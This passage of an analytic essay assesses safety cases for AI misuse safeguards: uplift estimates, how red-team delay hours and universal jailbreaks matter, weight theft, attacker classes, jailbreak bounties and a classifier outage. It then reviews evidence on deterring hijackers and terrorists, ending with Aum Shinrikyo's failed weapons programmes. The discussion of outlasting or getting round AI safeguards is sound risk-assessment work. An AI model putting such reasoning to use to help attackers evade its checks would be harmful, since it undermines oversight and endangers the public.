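These figures include harm that would have happened without any AI system. Suppose that without one, the chance of success would be zero at three months, 0.5% at 12 months and 3% at 36 months. The novices would then cause 0.005D of expected harm and the team 0.03D. Subtracting these leaves an uplift of 0.0094D for the novices and 0.02D for the team, so the team still accounts for about two-thirds of the total uplift. The equation as printed would give the novices an uplift of −0.0656D, which would imply that releasing the system reduced the expected harm from them.

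A corrected model can also estimate negative uplift, when safeguards are so strong that using the AI system wastes an attacker's time. If safeguards made all work take ten times as long, the novice who works for 12 months would have a 0.1% chance of success with the AI system, compared with 0.5% without it. A sensible attacker would ignore the system, so a developer should treat the uplift as zero rather than count on attackers to keep using a tool that slows them down.

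### 80 hours of what?

The model also shows that a red-team result of 80 hours means little unless we know whether an attacker has to spend those hours once or repeatedly. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on any question, puts most of their effort into finding it, while someone whose tricks each work on only one question has to find a new trick for each question.

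The table applies different delays to the same ten novices and the same team.

| Effect of the safeguards | Novices | Team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.080D | 0.100D |
| One delay of two weeks (80 working hours) | 0.070D | 0.099D |
| One delay of two months | 0.041D | 0.096D |
| All work takes three times as long | 0.014D | 0.050D |

A single delay of 80 hours reduces the risk from novices by only about 12%, and it hardly affects the team. Even a two-month delay makes little difference to people who planned to spend three years. To claim anything about patient attackers, a developer needs safeguards that keep delaying them, which means finding and fixing universal jailbreaks quickly.

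An average delay can also be misleading. Suppose that half the novices find a universal jailbreak immediately, while the other half never get any help. The average delay is infinite, yet the expected harm is 0.04D, nearly three times as much as when all work takes three times as long. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by treating E(r) as a random quantity that varies between people, so the developer has to average the risk over the different delays rather than put the average delay into the formula.

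Clymer and colleagues' simulation of a sudden failure models people who are partway through an attempt when a universal jailbreak appears. In their example, a novice who has worked for 12 months against the safeguards has made as much progress as they would have made in four months without them. After three more months with the jailbreak, the novice has made the equivalent of seven months' progress, and the chance of success has risen from 1.44% to 2.78%. The printed pseudo-code seems to count the earlier progress twice, which would give 4.22%. If the simulation does the same, it overstates the danger, and the developer would have more time to respond than Clymer and colleagues estimate.

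### What the model assumes about people

Clymer and colleagues ask experts on the threat to estimate willingness to pay, rather than taking it from data on cybercrime. The experts also estimate the number of attempts, the harm from a success and the chance of success without AI. Tests of the model's capabilities help estimate the chance of success with AI. The red team measures only how long it takes to evade the safeguards. Most of the calculation is therefore judgement, although it can look like a measurement.

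The result depends heavily on how many novices would persist and for how long, which is the hardest part of that judgement to check. In the example, all the remaining risk from novices comes from the one in ten who works for a year. If two in ten did so, and only five stopped after a month, the remaining risk would double to 0.029D. If it were still one in ten, but that person worked for two years, the risk would rise to 0.032D. Nobody has good data on how many would-be mass murderers would persist for one year or for two.

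Cybercrime data can't fill this gap, because f(t) has to describe people who are trying to cause mass harm.

One advantage is that the experts don't need to know why people stop. A novice may stop after three months because he has lost interest, spent his savings or fallen ill. The formula treats these reasons alike, so the developer doesn't have to separate deterrence from incapacity. But the developer does have to make the doubtful assumption that people with an AI system would stop at the same point as people without one. Someone who would have given up after a month of failure might carry on for a year if an AI system helped him make visible progress.

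The number of attempts is also fixed in the estimate. Some people might never start if they heard that the safeguards were good, which would make the true risk lower than the estimate. Others might start only because AI had made success seem possible. If they raised the number of novices from 10 to 20, the risk with safeguards would double, and the uplift would more than double because only 10 of the 20 would have tried without AI.

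The model measures the attacker's burden only in time, and the AI system can affect risk only by changing that time. An account ban therefore counts as a delay of a few days, and the model has no separate way to represent an arrest that ends the attempt. If the developer reports people and the police act, this makes safeguards look weaker than they are. But the model also ignores any increase in D, so an AI system that helped someone cause ten times as much harm, without making success quicker or more likely, would count as providing no uplift.

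Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but say that a developer can make them all conservative. For willingness to pay, this would mean assuming that novices are more persistent than experts expect. This is reasonable as long as the assumptions aren't so pessimistic that no useful system could pass. Clymer and colleagues share this concern, because estimates that are too cautious would burden companies and "risk 'crying wolf'".

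The method works best when an attacker needs many answers over a long period. If someone could cause great harm after three requests, safeguards that add two days per request would delay them by only six days. Clymer and colleagues say this kind of safety case is difficult to make for such harms, and they leave open the problem of harms that happen too fast for the developer to respond.

### The attackers outside the claim

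The calculation in the example safety case covers only novices, but the developer concludes that its AI system doesn't raise the risk of a whole class of harms above a threshold. To reach this conclusion, the developer also has to claim that the system could raise the risk that much only by helping novices in one particular way. The evidence for this claim is an expert assessment of what the model can do.

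In the invented example, this step could easily fail, because the team gets more uplift than all the novices together. An honest developer would have to either show that a real team would gain little from the AI system, perhaps because its members already have the skills, or limit the conclusion to novices and say that it has not assessed the risk from teams.

The argument also depends on attackers who are not novices. The developer has to show that its safeguards will stay in place, and Clymer and colleagues suggest doing so with evidence that nobody outside the company seems both motivated and able to remove them. That has to be true of states and professional thieves too. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and someone who steals them can run the model without the company's monitoring or bans. If the thief then published the weights, every novice in the example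 could use the unprotected model, and the risk from novices would rise from 0.0144D back to 0.08D.

Anthropic excludes some of these thieves from its security claims. In February 2026, it said most attackers would find it difficult to steal the weights of its better-protected models, but made an exception for sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers. According to ai.rud.is, the company repeated the exception in its August report and said that no leading AI developer can yet keep out the most capable states.

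A state that stole a model would probably prefer to keep it to itself. Anthropic also considers it unlikely that someone would steal a model and make an unprotected version widely available, partly because this could only happen if the company failed to notice and shut it down. That seems plausible, but a claim about novices then depends on a judgement about very different attackers.

Against attackers outside the claim, other protections may work better than making an AI system harder to misuse. Clymer and colleagues mention measures that make society more resilient, which could lower D or the chance of success. If better preparation halved the harm from a successful attack, it would halve the expected harm from both the novices and the team, however patient they were.

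### Where thieves are the right people to study

Even if the attacker doesn't want money, some of the other people who matter to a safety case do. A novice who can't find a jailbreak might try to buy one, and the economics of cybercrime probably describes the seller fairly well. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, which is more than the entire budget of the novice in the example safety case, so a seller with only that buyer would do better to report the jailbreak to Anthropic. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers go further and buy jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay.

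This is a good argument about novices, but it hardly applies to a team with $1 million, which could outbid the company. Even for novices it has a weakness, because a seller can sell the same jailbreak more than once. Ten buyers at $5,000 each would together pay more than the bounty. Anthropic's answer is that the seller would need every buyer to keep the jailbreak secret, when any of them could report it and claim the bounty. Each extra sale makes a report more likely, much as each use of an exploit in Schechter and Smith's model risks exposing the flaw.

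The bounty doesn't help if someone publishes a jailbreak for free. In 2025, Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. By February 2026 it knew of none since introducing stronger classifiers the previous May, although it had taken longer than it hoped to fix some it found privately. Even if its original expectation had been right, an attacker willing to wait a week or so would often have found one, so the protection would have depended on attackers needing new answers on days when no jailbreak was public.

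Thieves' behavior can also be evidence of how hard an attack is. Prompt injection hijacks an AI agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as a web page. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic argues that if criminals could reliably hijack agents with few restrictions, they would already be doing so on a large scale to get free computing. No such operation is known, which is some evidence that reliably hijacking these agents is very hard.

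That argument assumes only that if skilled people with a strong financial motive can't do something, less skilled people probably can't either. It doesn't require terrorists and thieves to want the same things. It is one of the better ways to use evidence from cybercrime in a claim about novices, but it wouldn't support a claim about a state more skilled than the criminals. It would also fail if the criminals had succeeded and kept quiet about it.

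### Which attackers developers name

In February 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, published *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. Its five principles form a step-by-step plan. Clymer and colleagues follow the plan in their example, starting with a detailed description of the attacker and the dangerous scenario. Describing the attacker first makes it harder for a developer to test its safeguards and then decide which attackers the results apply to.

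Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Earlier versions of its policy listed the protections that each level of capability required. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future models and prefers to specify what a developer should argue and which attackers the argument should address. In the July 2026 version, the argument should cover more attackers as models become more capable. The range is widest for models that could automate the work of top research teams, where it includes even the company's own employees, up to the chief executive.

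These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow all of them unilaterally. For models that could help to develop new chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that the argument cover well-resourced attackers, but it commits only to protections at least as strong as those it already has against known weapons, applied to more kinds of request. Those protections make an exception for state-backed attackers, so Anthropic's present commitments are designed to stop a narrower range of attackers than it thinks a strong argument should cover.

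The set of attackers that a security label covers can also change. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the attackers it covers. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that, for chemical and biological weapons, the main danger was that many people would get hold of an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this.

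In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. In their example safety case, Clymer and colleagues define one as somebody with little or no relevant experience. A recent biology graduate could therefore be a novice under OpenAI's definition but not under theirs. A developer that used the example safety case to show it had dealt with OpenAI's "High" risk might leave out many of the people OpenAI counts as novices.

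Even a clear definition of the class doesn't specify how many of its members the AI system has to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the threshold could refer to 0.01% of novices or to all of them. If a million people have the right background, that could mean 100 people or the full million.

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for biology and chemistry covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could make a biological threat without human help once connected to the right equipment. In the second case, the attacker's skill hardly matters. It also hardly matters for the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, which describes what the model can do without naming a class of attacker. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra, a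 then-unreleased model, had reached this threshold.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks at the point where a model significantly helps attackers with low to medium resources.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, is the best-known attempt to put numbers on attackers' resources. It describes five levels of attacker who might try to steal a model, each with a rough limit on what they would spend on one operation.

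| Level | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur's attempt | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional's opportunistic attempt | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A cybercrime gang's operation | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's ordinary operation | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top priority | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

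RAND pairs these classes of attacker with five levels of security, and Anthropic recommends protection roughly in line with the fourth level for models that could help develop new weapons. The levels are useful because they define how much effort a defence has to withstand. "Secure against ten professionals who spend several months and $1 million" is much clearer than "secure against criminals".

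RAND's levels don't transfer easily to misuse because they describe people trying to break into a company, and even the amateur is broadly competent in computer security. The novice in the example safety case has a budget between levels 2 and 3 but may have no relevant skill. Time, money and staff also increase together in RAND's table, which doesn't fit an extremist who lives on savings and works alone for three years, with the budget of level 1 or 2 but the time of level 5.

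### People who fit none of the classes

Any set of attacker classes leaves some people near the boundaries. Someone with a doctorate in laboratory biology and $5,000 is neither a novice by Clymer and colleagues' definition nor a well-resourced team. Righetti counted roughly 150,000 people with such doctorates. Three graduates with $200,000 are too rich and too skilled to count as novices, but fall far short of the multimillion-dollar programme that Anthropic gives as an example of a well-resourced team. If a developer proves its case for novices and leaves the rest to governments, nobody may be responsible for guarding against these people.

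Skill may also be a poor guide to how dangerous someone is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared real attacks that used AI with a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Its findings challenge the usual assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques is a good measure of the risk they pose. This makes sense if an AI system supplies much of the skill. The paper covers only cyberattacks, where AI can do much of the work itself, so skill may be a better guide to danger for weapons that someone has to make by hand.

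A developer can reduce the problem by defining classes by things that AI doesn't supply so easily, such as money, equipment and the number of people. It also has to define skill as what people could do before they had the AI system. Otherwise a novice who learned enough from the system would count as an expert, and the developer could exclude that person from its claim.

Naming a class makes it easier to recognise when a safeguard has failed. For example, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological classifiers hadn't run for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, on the platforms that outside contractors used to give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had this access, and that many of the firms that vetted them couldn't have screened out "even CB-1 threat actors".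 *CB Threat Models* explains that CB-1 is Anthropic's label for the danger from people with basic technical training who might make known weapons.

Anthropic later reviewed the conversations it had kept. According to ai.rud.is, an automated check flagged 62 that were not part of authorised testing, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. The company had to rely on this later check because the fault that turned off the classifiers had also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic might still have been able to defend a general claim to have "robust safeguards", since most users were never affected. Because it had made a claim specifically about people with basic training, it could say that this claim did not hold on those platforms for eleven months.

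## Whether ideologically motivated attackers respond to cost: hijacking and terrorism

From 5 January 1973, American airlines had to search every passenger and every carry-on bag for weapons. Some hijackers wanted a ransom, many wanted to get to Cuba, and a few wanted a government to release prisoners or change its policies. Hijacking is therefore probably the closest thing we have to a direct test of whether an obstacle that deters ordinary criminals also deters people with a cause.

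### Before and after the metal detectors

Hijackers attacked 124 American airliners in the five years before the searches began and 11 in the next three and three-quarter years, a fall from about 25 a year to three. Hijackings outside the United States also fell, from about 35 a year to 15, so some of the American decline might have happened without the searches.

*An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* (Landes, 1978) estimated how the number of hijackings before 1973 varied with the chance of capture, the chance of prison and the length of the sentence. It then forecast how many hijackings there would have been if airlines had not searched every passenger and the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level. The paper's conclusion gives a range of 41 to 67 hijackings on top of the 11 that took place. The 67 is probably a slip, because the forecasts in the body of the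 paper, and the cost calculations based on them, stop at 60. Even the lowest forecast implies that the new measures prevented 79% of hijackings.

Landes also tested whether hijacking was a passing fad, which would make the apparent effect of American deterrence a coincidence. If it was, the same American deterrence figures should have predicted hijackings abroad equally well, but they did not.

One group of hijackers behaved as the economic model predicts. In November 1971, a man using the name D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 and was never found. Seventeen others then tried to escape by parachute with a ransom. Three died and the authorities caught the other 14. The average haul over all 18 attempts was about $11,000, and the average prison sentence was 43 years. People had stopped trying by the end of 1972, before the compulsory searches started.

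More surprisingly, mentally ill hijackers seem to have been deterred as well. If deterrence worked only on sane people, the mentally ill should have made up a growing share of those who still tried. Landes found that 15 of 60 captured offenders (25%) went to mental institutions before 1973, and 2 of 12 (17%) afterwards. Twelve people is a tiny sample, and one more committal would have left the share unchanged, but there is no sign in these figures that the searches deterred only people who were thinking clearly.

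Landes did not separate terrorists from other hijackers. There can't have been many terrorists in his data, since 96% of offenders in 1969 were trying to reach Cuba.

### One barrier, two motives

Dugan and colleagues compared terrorist hijackings with other hijackings, which Landes had not done. They used 826 of the 828 attempted hijackings worldwide before 1986 for which they had detailed information. They classed a hijacking as terrorist if the hijackers used force or threats in pursuit of a political, economic, religious or social goal. This gave them 123 terrorist hijackings and 700 others, with a few left unclassified.

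They used a hazard model, which estimates how quickly one event follows another. The hazard is the rate at which a new hijacking occurs, given how long it has been since the last one. In their model it is

h(Y) = λ₀(Y) × exp(β₁ × policies + β₂ × purpose + β₃ × context)

where Y is the number of days since the last attempt and λ₀(Y) is a baseline rate. Each policy variable switches from zero to one when the policy starts. "Purpose" records whether the last hijackers were terrorists, wanted money or wanted to reach Cuba, and "context" includes the year and how successful recent hijackings had been. To read a policy's coefficient β, we take exp(β), which is the hazard afterwards as a fraction of what it would otherwise have been. A coefficient of −0.69 means that the policy halved the rate of hijacking.

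The important variable, labelled "metal detectors", starts in early February 1973 and covers three changes that came within about a month of each other: the introduction of metal detectors, an agreement between the United States and Cuba to return or prosecute hijackers, and a requirement that American airports station police at passenger checkpoints. Dugan and colleagues could not separate their effects.

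| | Non-terrorist | Terrorist |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hijackings | 700 | 123 |
| Coefficient (standard error) | −0.996 (0.184) | −0.644 (0.410) |
| Estimated change in rate | 63% fall | 47% fall |
| 95% confidence interval | 47% to 74% fall | 76% fall to 17% rise |

According to the abstract, the policies significantly reduced non-terrorist hijackings but not terrorist ones. A hasty reader could conclude that metal detectors deter criminals but not terrorists.

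### Why this is weak evidence that terrorists ignore costs

The best estimate is that terrorist hijackings fell by almost half, but there were too few of them for a precise estimate, and the result is not statistically significant. The hazard ratio plausibly lies between 0.24 and 1.17, which is consistent with no effect but also with a larger fall than the one for other hijackers.

The result also just missed statistical significance. A fall of 49% would have been significant under the test Dugan and colleagues used. A study this imprecise would fail to detect a real fall of 47% slightly more than half the time.

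To find out whether terrorists respond less than other people, we have to compare the two groups directly. It isn't enough to find a significant effect in one and not in the other. The coefficients differ by 0.352, and the standard error of that difference is

√(0.184² + 0.410²) ≈ 0.449

Dividing the first number by the second gives z = 0.78, well below the 1.96 researchers usually require for statistical significance. If the two groups had responded identically, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than 40% of the time. Dugan and colleagues report this figure and say it offers only weak support for their hypothesis.

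If anything, the result is weak evidence that terrorists do respond, contrary to what the abstract suggests. An estimate of −0.644 is a little over twice as likely if terrorists responded to the 1973 measures as strongly as everybody else as it is if the measures had no effect on them.

The study also found that non-terrorist hijackings became more frequent after a run of recent successes, as we would expect if people copy what works, while terrorist hijackings showed no such pattern. This hints that terrorists are different, but the estimates are again too imprecise to show that the two groups differ.

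### Where the flights began

Even the gap between 63% and 47% may have little to do with motive. Metal detectors came to American airports first and spread to other countries gradually. More than a third of the non-terrorist hijackings began in the United States, but only five of the terrorist ones did.

Dugan and colleagues also estimated that the 1973 measures cut the rate of hijacking by 80% for flights from American airports and by 48% for flights from elsewhere. The 48% is almost the same as the 47% fall for terrorists, so terrorists may have responded less only because they usually boarded at airports with weaker security. A fair test would compare terrorists with other hijackers at the same airports, or at least at airports that introduced detectors at the same time. This would require the dates when other countries tightened their security, which the study didn't have.

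The model also may not isolate the effects of particular policies. In January 1972, a year before the metal detectors, American regulators ordered tighter screening of passengers. The order applied only to American airports, so it should have had little effect elsewhere. But in the model, the rate of hijackings from other countries' airports fell by 40% after the order, while the rate from American ones nearly doubled. Terrorist hijackings, hardly any of which began in the United States, fell by 64%, though this estimate is not significant. The order probably didn't cause any of these changes. The estimates seem to reflect something else that was changing at about the same time, and the 1973 estimates could have the same problem. However, the 1973 estimates have some support, because the effect was no longer significant when Dugan and colleagues replaced the February 1973 date with later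 ones.

### Motive or organisation?

Terrorist hijackers also differ from other hijackers in ways besides motive. *A Situational Model for Distinguishing Terrorist and Non-Terrorist Aerial Hijackings, 1948–2007* (Fahey, LaFree and colleagues, 2011) compared 122 terrorist hijackings with 897 others. Signs of organisational resources clearly distinguished the two groups, but signs that the hijackers wanted publicity did so only partly. Earlier research it cites found that terrorist groups planned their hijackings better and used more people and weapons.

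This fits another 2005 finding by Dugan and colleagues, that terrorists who attempted a hijacking had 3.6 times the odds of success of other hijackers. The official definition of success they used would count the hijackings of 11 September 2001 as failures, because the hijackers did not land or escape. If terrorists did respond less to metal detectors, that may be because they were better at getting weapons past them, rather than more willing to accept the risk. Google's login data had the same ambiguity, because the attackers who put the most effort into each victim also had the best tools.

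The label "terrorist" is also less reliable than it looks. The 2011 study covers 22 more years than the 2005 one and uses the same definition, but it includes one fewer terrorist hijacking. There were certainly terrorist hijackings after 1985, so the researchers must have dropped or relabelled some earlier cases. Motives can overlap too. In November 1972, one group of hijackers made political demands, asked for $2 million and diverted the plane to Cuba.

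### The hijackers who never reached the plane

Any of these falls could also reflect arrests rather than deterrence, because the official data used by Dugan and colleagues count a hijacking only if the hijacker got past the security gate. Someone whom the police arrested with a gun at the metal detector does not appear in the data.

The data would look the same if just as many terrorists had set out as before and the detectors had caught 47% of them. In that case, we could learn nothing from the fall about how willing terrorists are to attempt harder attacks.

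Dugan and colleagues suggest that deterrence may have mattered, because the more visible security measure seems to have worked better. Metal detectors are conspicuous, and would-be hijackers would soon have heard about them. The tighter screening of 1972 was much less visible, and a check can't deter people who don't know about it. This evidence is suggestive at most, since the detectors may just have been better at catching people.

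### What terrorists did instead

Terrorists deterred from hijacking may switch to other kinds of attack. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) looked for this displacement in quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They used a vector autoregression, a model in which the number of each type of attack depends on the recent numbers of every type. They added the dates of new policies to the model to see whether a measure against one kind of attack was followed by a change in the others.

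After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but there were more kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which terrorists barricaded themselves in with hostages. Fortifying American embassies similarly led to fewer sieges and more assassinations in the long run.

Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, think this substitution makes sense. Hijackings and kidnappings can both produce a ransom, the release of prisoners and heavy press coverage, so a group that finds one too difficult can try the other. Other kinds of hostage-taking rose sharply in the three years after January 1973, as hijackings collapsed.

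If this account is right, terrorists are sensitive to cost, since otherwise they would have kept hijacking planes. A group that switches to kidnapping because airports have become difficult is behaving much like a burglar who sees an alarm and tries next door. The extra cost seems to have affected how groups attacked more than whether they did, and the evidence doesn't show that it made anyone give up violence.

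This account may be wrong, though, because the data count attacks without tracking particular groups. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler say their figures include American flights diverted to Cuba for political purposes, including asylum. Many of those hijackers only wanted to leave the country, so kidnapping a diplomat would have been a poor substitute. The metal detectors may have stopped asylum seekers while kidnappings rose for unrelated reasons. To show displacement, a researcher would have to find groups that hijacked planes before 1973 and see what they did next.

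Enders and Sandler also found that incidents involving diplomats fell after airports installed the detectors, although the detectors did nothing to protect diplomats elsewhere. Making one kind of attack harder can therefore reduce another kind instead of increasing it, for example if a group needs the same people for both.

Hijackers also found ways round the detectors. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe how some smuggled plastic guns aboard in the late 1970s, and how others in the early 1980s carried bottles of liquid that they said was flammable and threatened to set alight. Hijackings from American airports had fallen to two in 1973, by the count Dugan and colleagues use, but there were 20 in 1980 and 21 in 1983. Many of these later hijackers wanted to go to Cuba. The detectors deterred ordinary offenders only until hijackers found easy ways round them, such as a cheap bottle of liquid.

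### Did the number of attacks fall overall?

The most systematic attempt to add up these effects is *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006), a review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes summaries of research on social policy. It found more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, but only seven evaluated a policy with even moderate rigour, and five of those dealt with airport security.

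| | Average change per period | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hijackings | −6.25 | −8.79 to −3.14 |
| Other terrorist events | +6.75 | +3.68 to +9.82 |
| All findings together | −0.96 | −2.91 to +1.00 |

The figures can't show that terrorists replaced each lost hijacking with another kind of attack, because the bottom row is a weighted average of many separate findings, not a total. If there had been 6.25 fewer hijackings and 6.75 more attacks of other kinds, the total would have risen by 0.5.

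The findings in the middle row also overlap. Some count types of attack, such as assassinations, while others count events in which somebody died, so one assassination can count toward both. A "period" is a quarter in most of the studies but a month in one. Several of the studies share authors and draw on the same chronologies of terrorism, so they do not independently confirm each other. Lum and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and say the pooled results are only illustrative.

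CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, calls airport screening "Promising", but only for reducing hijackings. It warns that the five studies are too old to show much about modern airport security. None of them has data from after 1996.

There is fairly good evidence that hijackings fell and some evidence that other attacks increased, but nobody has reliably measured how much of the fall the increase offset.

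### Would displacement be a gain?

The shift from hijackings to kidnappings may have led to more deaths in the 1970s. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that kidnappings caused more casualties than hijackings in that decade. According to NSF, the American science funding agency, Sandler concluded more generally that attacking people instead of facilities may have led to fewer incidents but more harm to people.

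The hijackers mostly wanted hostages and publicity rather than as many deaths as possible, so there was no reason for their second choice of attack to be less deadly. But an extremist who swaps a biological weapon for a simpler one will probably kill far fewer people.

A safeguard could prevent most of the expected harm even if the attacker still attacks with another weapon. An attacker with a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people with a biological weapon would kill 1,000 people in expectation. If a safeguard makes him settle for a bomb with an 80% chance of killing ten people, the expected number of deaths falls to eight, a reduction of about 99%.

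This depends on his having had a real chance of success with the biological weapon. If he was so inept that his chance was one in 100,000, driving him to the bomb would increase the expected deaths from one to eight. Someone that inept might well fail with the bomb too, which would make displacement less harmful. But if the expected deaths from the bomb remain at eight, the safeguard does more good than harm only if his original chance was better than one in 12,500. We can therefore usually welcome displacement to an ordinary weapon, but the benefit comes mainly from the attackers who had some prospect of succeeding.

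The gain also depends on his changing weapons, not just AI models.

### Hijackers were not trying to kill thousands

Most terrorist groups before the 1990s were left-wing or nationalist. In *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019) say that the left-wing groups generally wanted to limit casualties, while the religious fundamentalist groups that became prominent later wanted as many as possible. In their data, religious groups made up 14% of those formed before 1990 and 30% of those formed afterwards.

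The hijackings that Dugan and colleagues analysed ended in 1985, so most of the terrorists among them probably did not want to kill everyone aboard. A hijacker who wants to exchange passengers for prisoners needs to stay alive long enough to negotiate, so he has more reason than a suicide attacker to fear a metal detector. Even a precise finding that these terrorists responded to cost would not show that people who want mass casualties do.

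Gaibulloev and Sandler nevertheless think that terrorist groups in general adjust their attacks to the defences they face, partly because they want to survive as organisations. Al-Qaeda's reported caution suggests this is plausible for religious groups as well as left-wing ones. It is less plausible for a lone individual with no organisation to preserve.

### Things people won't sell

There is better evidence that some people refuse to trade their cause for money. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) presented Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students with hypothetical peace deals. Each deal required their side to give up something important, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Some versions added a material benefit, such as money, and others added a symbolic concession by the enemy.

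Among people who regarded the issue as sacred, meaning that no benefit could justify giving it up, the material benefit increased violent opposition to the deal, while a symbolic concession reduced it. These people seem to have found the material benefit insulting, although an economist would normally expect a bribe to make a bad deal at least slightly more attractive.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to buy off a committed extremist. It matters less for safeguards, which make one way of pursuing a cause harder without requiring attackers to give the cause up. A settler who would not give up land for any sum might still compare prices before buying a fence to defend it, and an extremist can hold a cause sacred without feeling that way about any particular weapon. The participants were also answering questions about imaginary treaties, so their answers don't show how many months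 they would spend on a difficult plot.

The study does suggest that a badly chosen penalty could strengthen someone's motive. Military retaliation is a clearer example. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that after the United States bombed Libya in April 1986, attacks on American and British interests jumped for about three months and took about a year to return to their previous average. Lum and colleagues found that the increase was mainly in threats and minor attacks, not in attacks that take more resources. The attacks on Dutch targets after police took down the Webstresser booter may have been a similar reaction on a smaller scale. A chatbot's refusal seems unlikely to provoke this much anger.

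### How irrational are terrorists?

Calling terrorists irrational, as people often do, doesn't show that nothing will deter them. *Terrorism* (Caplan, 2006) explains that "irrational" can mean that someone doesn't respond to incentives, acts against their narrow self-interest, or has systematically wrong beliefs about the world.

He then grades people by how far they depart from the self-interested, well-informed person of economic theory. The typical sympathiser, who supports a terrorist group but doesn't fight for it, departs only slightly. Active terrorists arguably act against their self-interest and hold unreasonable beliefs, and suicide terrorists probably do both. But someone who does both can still respond to incentives.

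The threat of prison can't do much to deter an attacker who plans to die, but he has a strong reason to care whether the attack will work, because he can die only once. If a new checkpoint cuts his chance of success from 60% to 20%, and another target that he values equally offers 40%, he should switch, even if he doesn't fear punishment or want money. If he has no other target, however, he may still go ahead with a 20% chance.

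False beliefs are harder to plan for. As in Becker's rule, whether an attacker is deterred depends on how likely he thinks he is to succeed. A man convinced that God will guide him past the guards may not be deterred by a defence that he is almost certainly incapable of beating. Another may give up because he believes a rumour that a weak defence is impenetrable. An 80-hour red-team result would poorly predict what either would do, because both misjudge how hard the safeguard is to beat.

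## What has limited groups that sought mass casualties

Unlike most hijackers, a few groups have wanted to kill thousands of people and spent years trying to do it with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They have killed far fewer than they hoped. Perhaps the cost deterred them, they lacked the skill, the police stopped them, or they changed their minds. The reason matters because a capable AI system could supply missing skill but could not stop the police from raiding a laboratory.

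### A sect with a billion dollars

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga school that opened in Tokyo in the 1980s. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, predicted the end of the world and at first promised to prevent it. In 1990 he and 24 followers stood for parliament. The campaign cost about $7 million, and Asahara received 1,783 of roughly 500,000 votes. He took the defeat as a sign that Aum should bring the end of the world forward. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) gives the fullest account of how the group tried to do this, and draws on interviews with several former leaders, some of them on death row.

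Aum had plenty of money. In *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations cited Japanese government estimates that Aum's assets exceeded 100 billion yen, or about $1 billion. Committed members handed over everything they owned. Aum also ran computer shops and noodle restaurants, sold Asahara's bathwater at $20 a bottle, and apparently collected $9.2 million from one community for agreeing to leave.

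Aum also had trained people. The leaders of its weapons programmes included a physicist, a doctor, a former doctoral student in virology and a chemist with a master's degree. The chemist reportedly joined because Aum's research facilities were better than his university's.

Aum's largest project was a factory for the nerve agent sarin. About 100 members eventually worked there, and a United Nations estimate put the cost of the building and its contents at $30 million. That is 1,000 times the novice's whole budget in the example safety case, and three times the budget RAND assumes for an ordinary operation by a leading state. Danzig and colleagues at first believed the factory had produced a little sarin, but after more interviews concluded it had never produced any.

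### Thirty releases and no casualties

In 1990, Aum members used trucks to spray what they thought was a deadly toxin in and around Tokyo 20 to 40 times. Nobody fell ill, and nobody outside the group noticed. In the summer of 1993, they probably sprayed anthrax from trucks another 10 to 20 times, but the strain was a harmless one used in vaccines.

Repeated releases probably did little to improve Aum's chances of killing someone, because the material was almost certainly useless every time. If each release had instead had an independent 10% chance of killing someone, 30 releases would have given Aum a 96% chance of at least one success. Trying again helps an attacker only if he can find out what went wrong, and Aum couldn't. The head of the biological programme blamed the spraying equipment, others blamed the bacteria, and the need for secrecy kept them from asking an outside expert.

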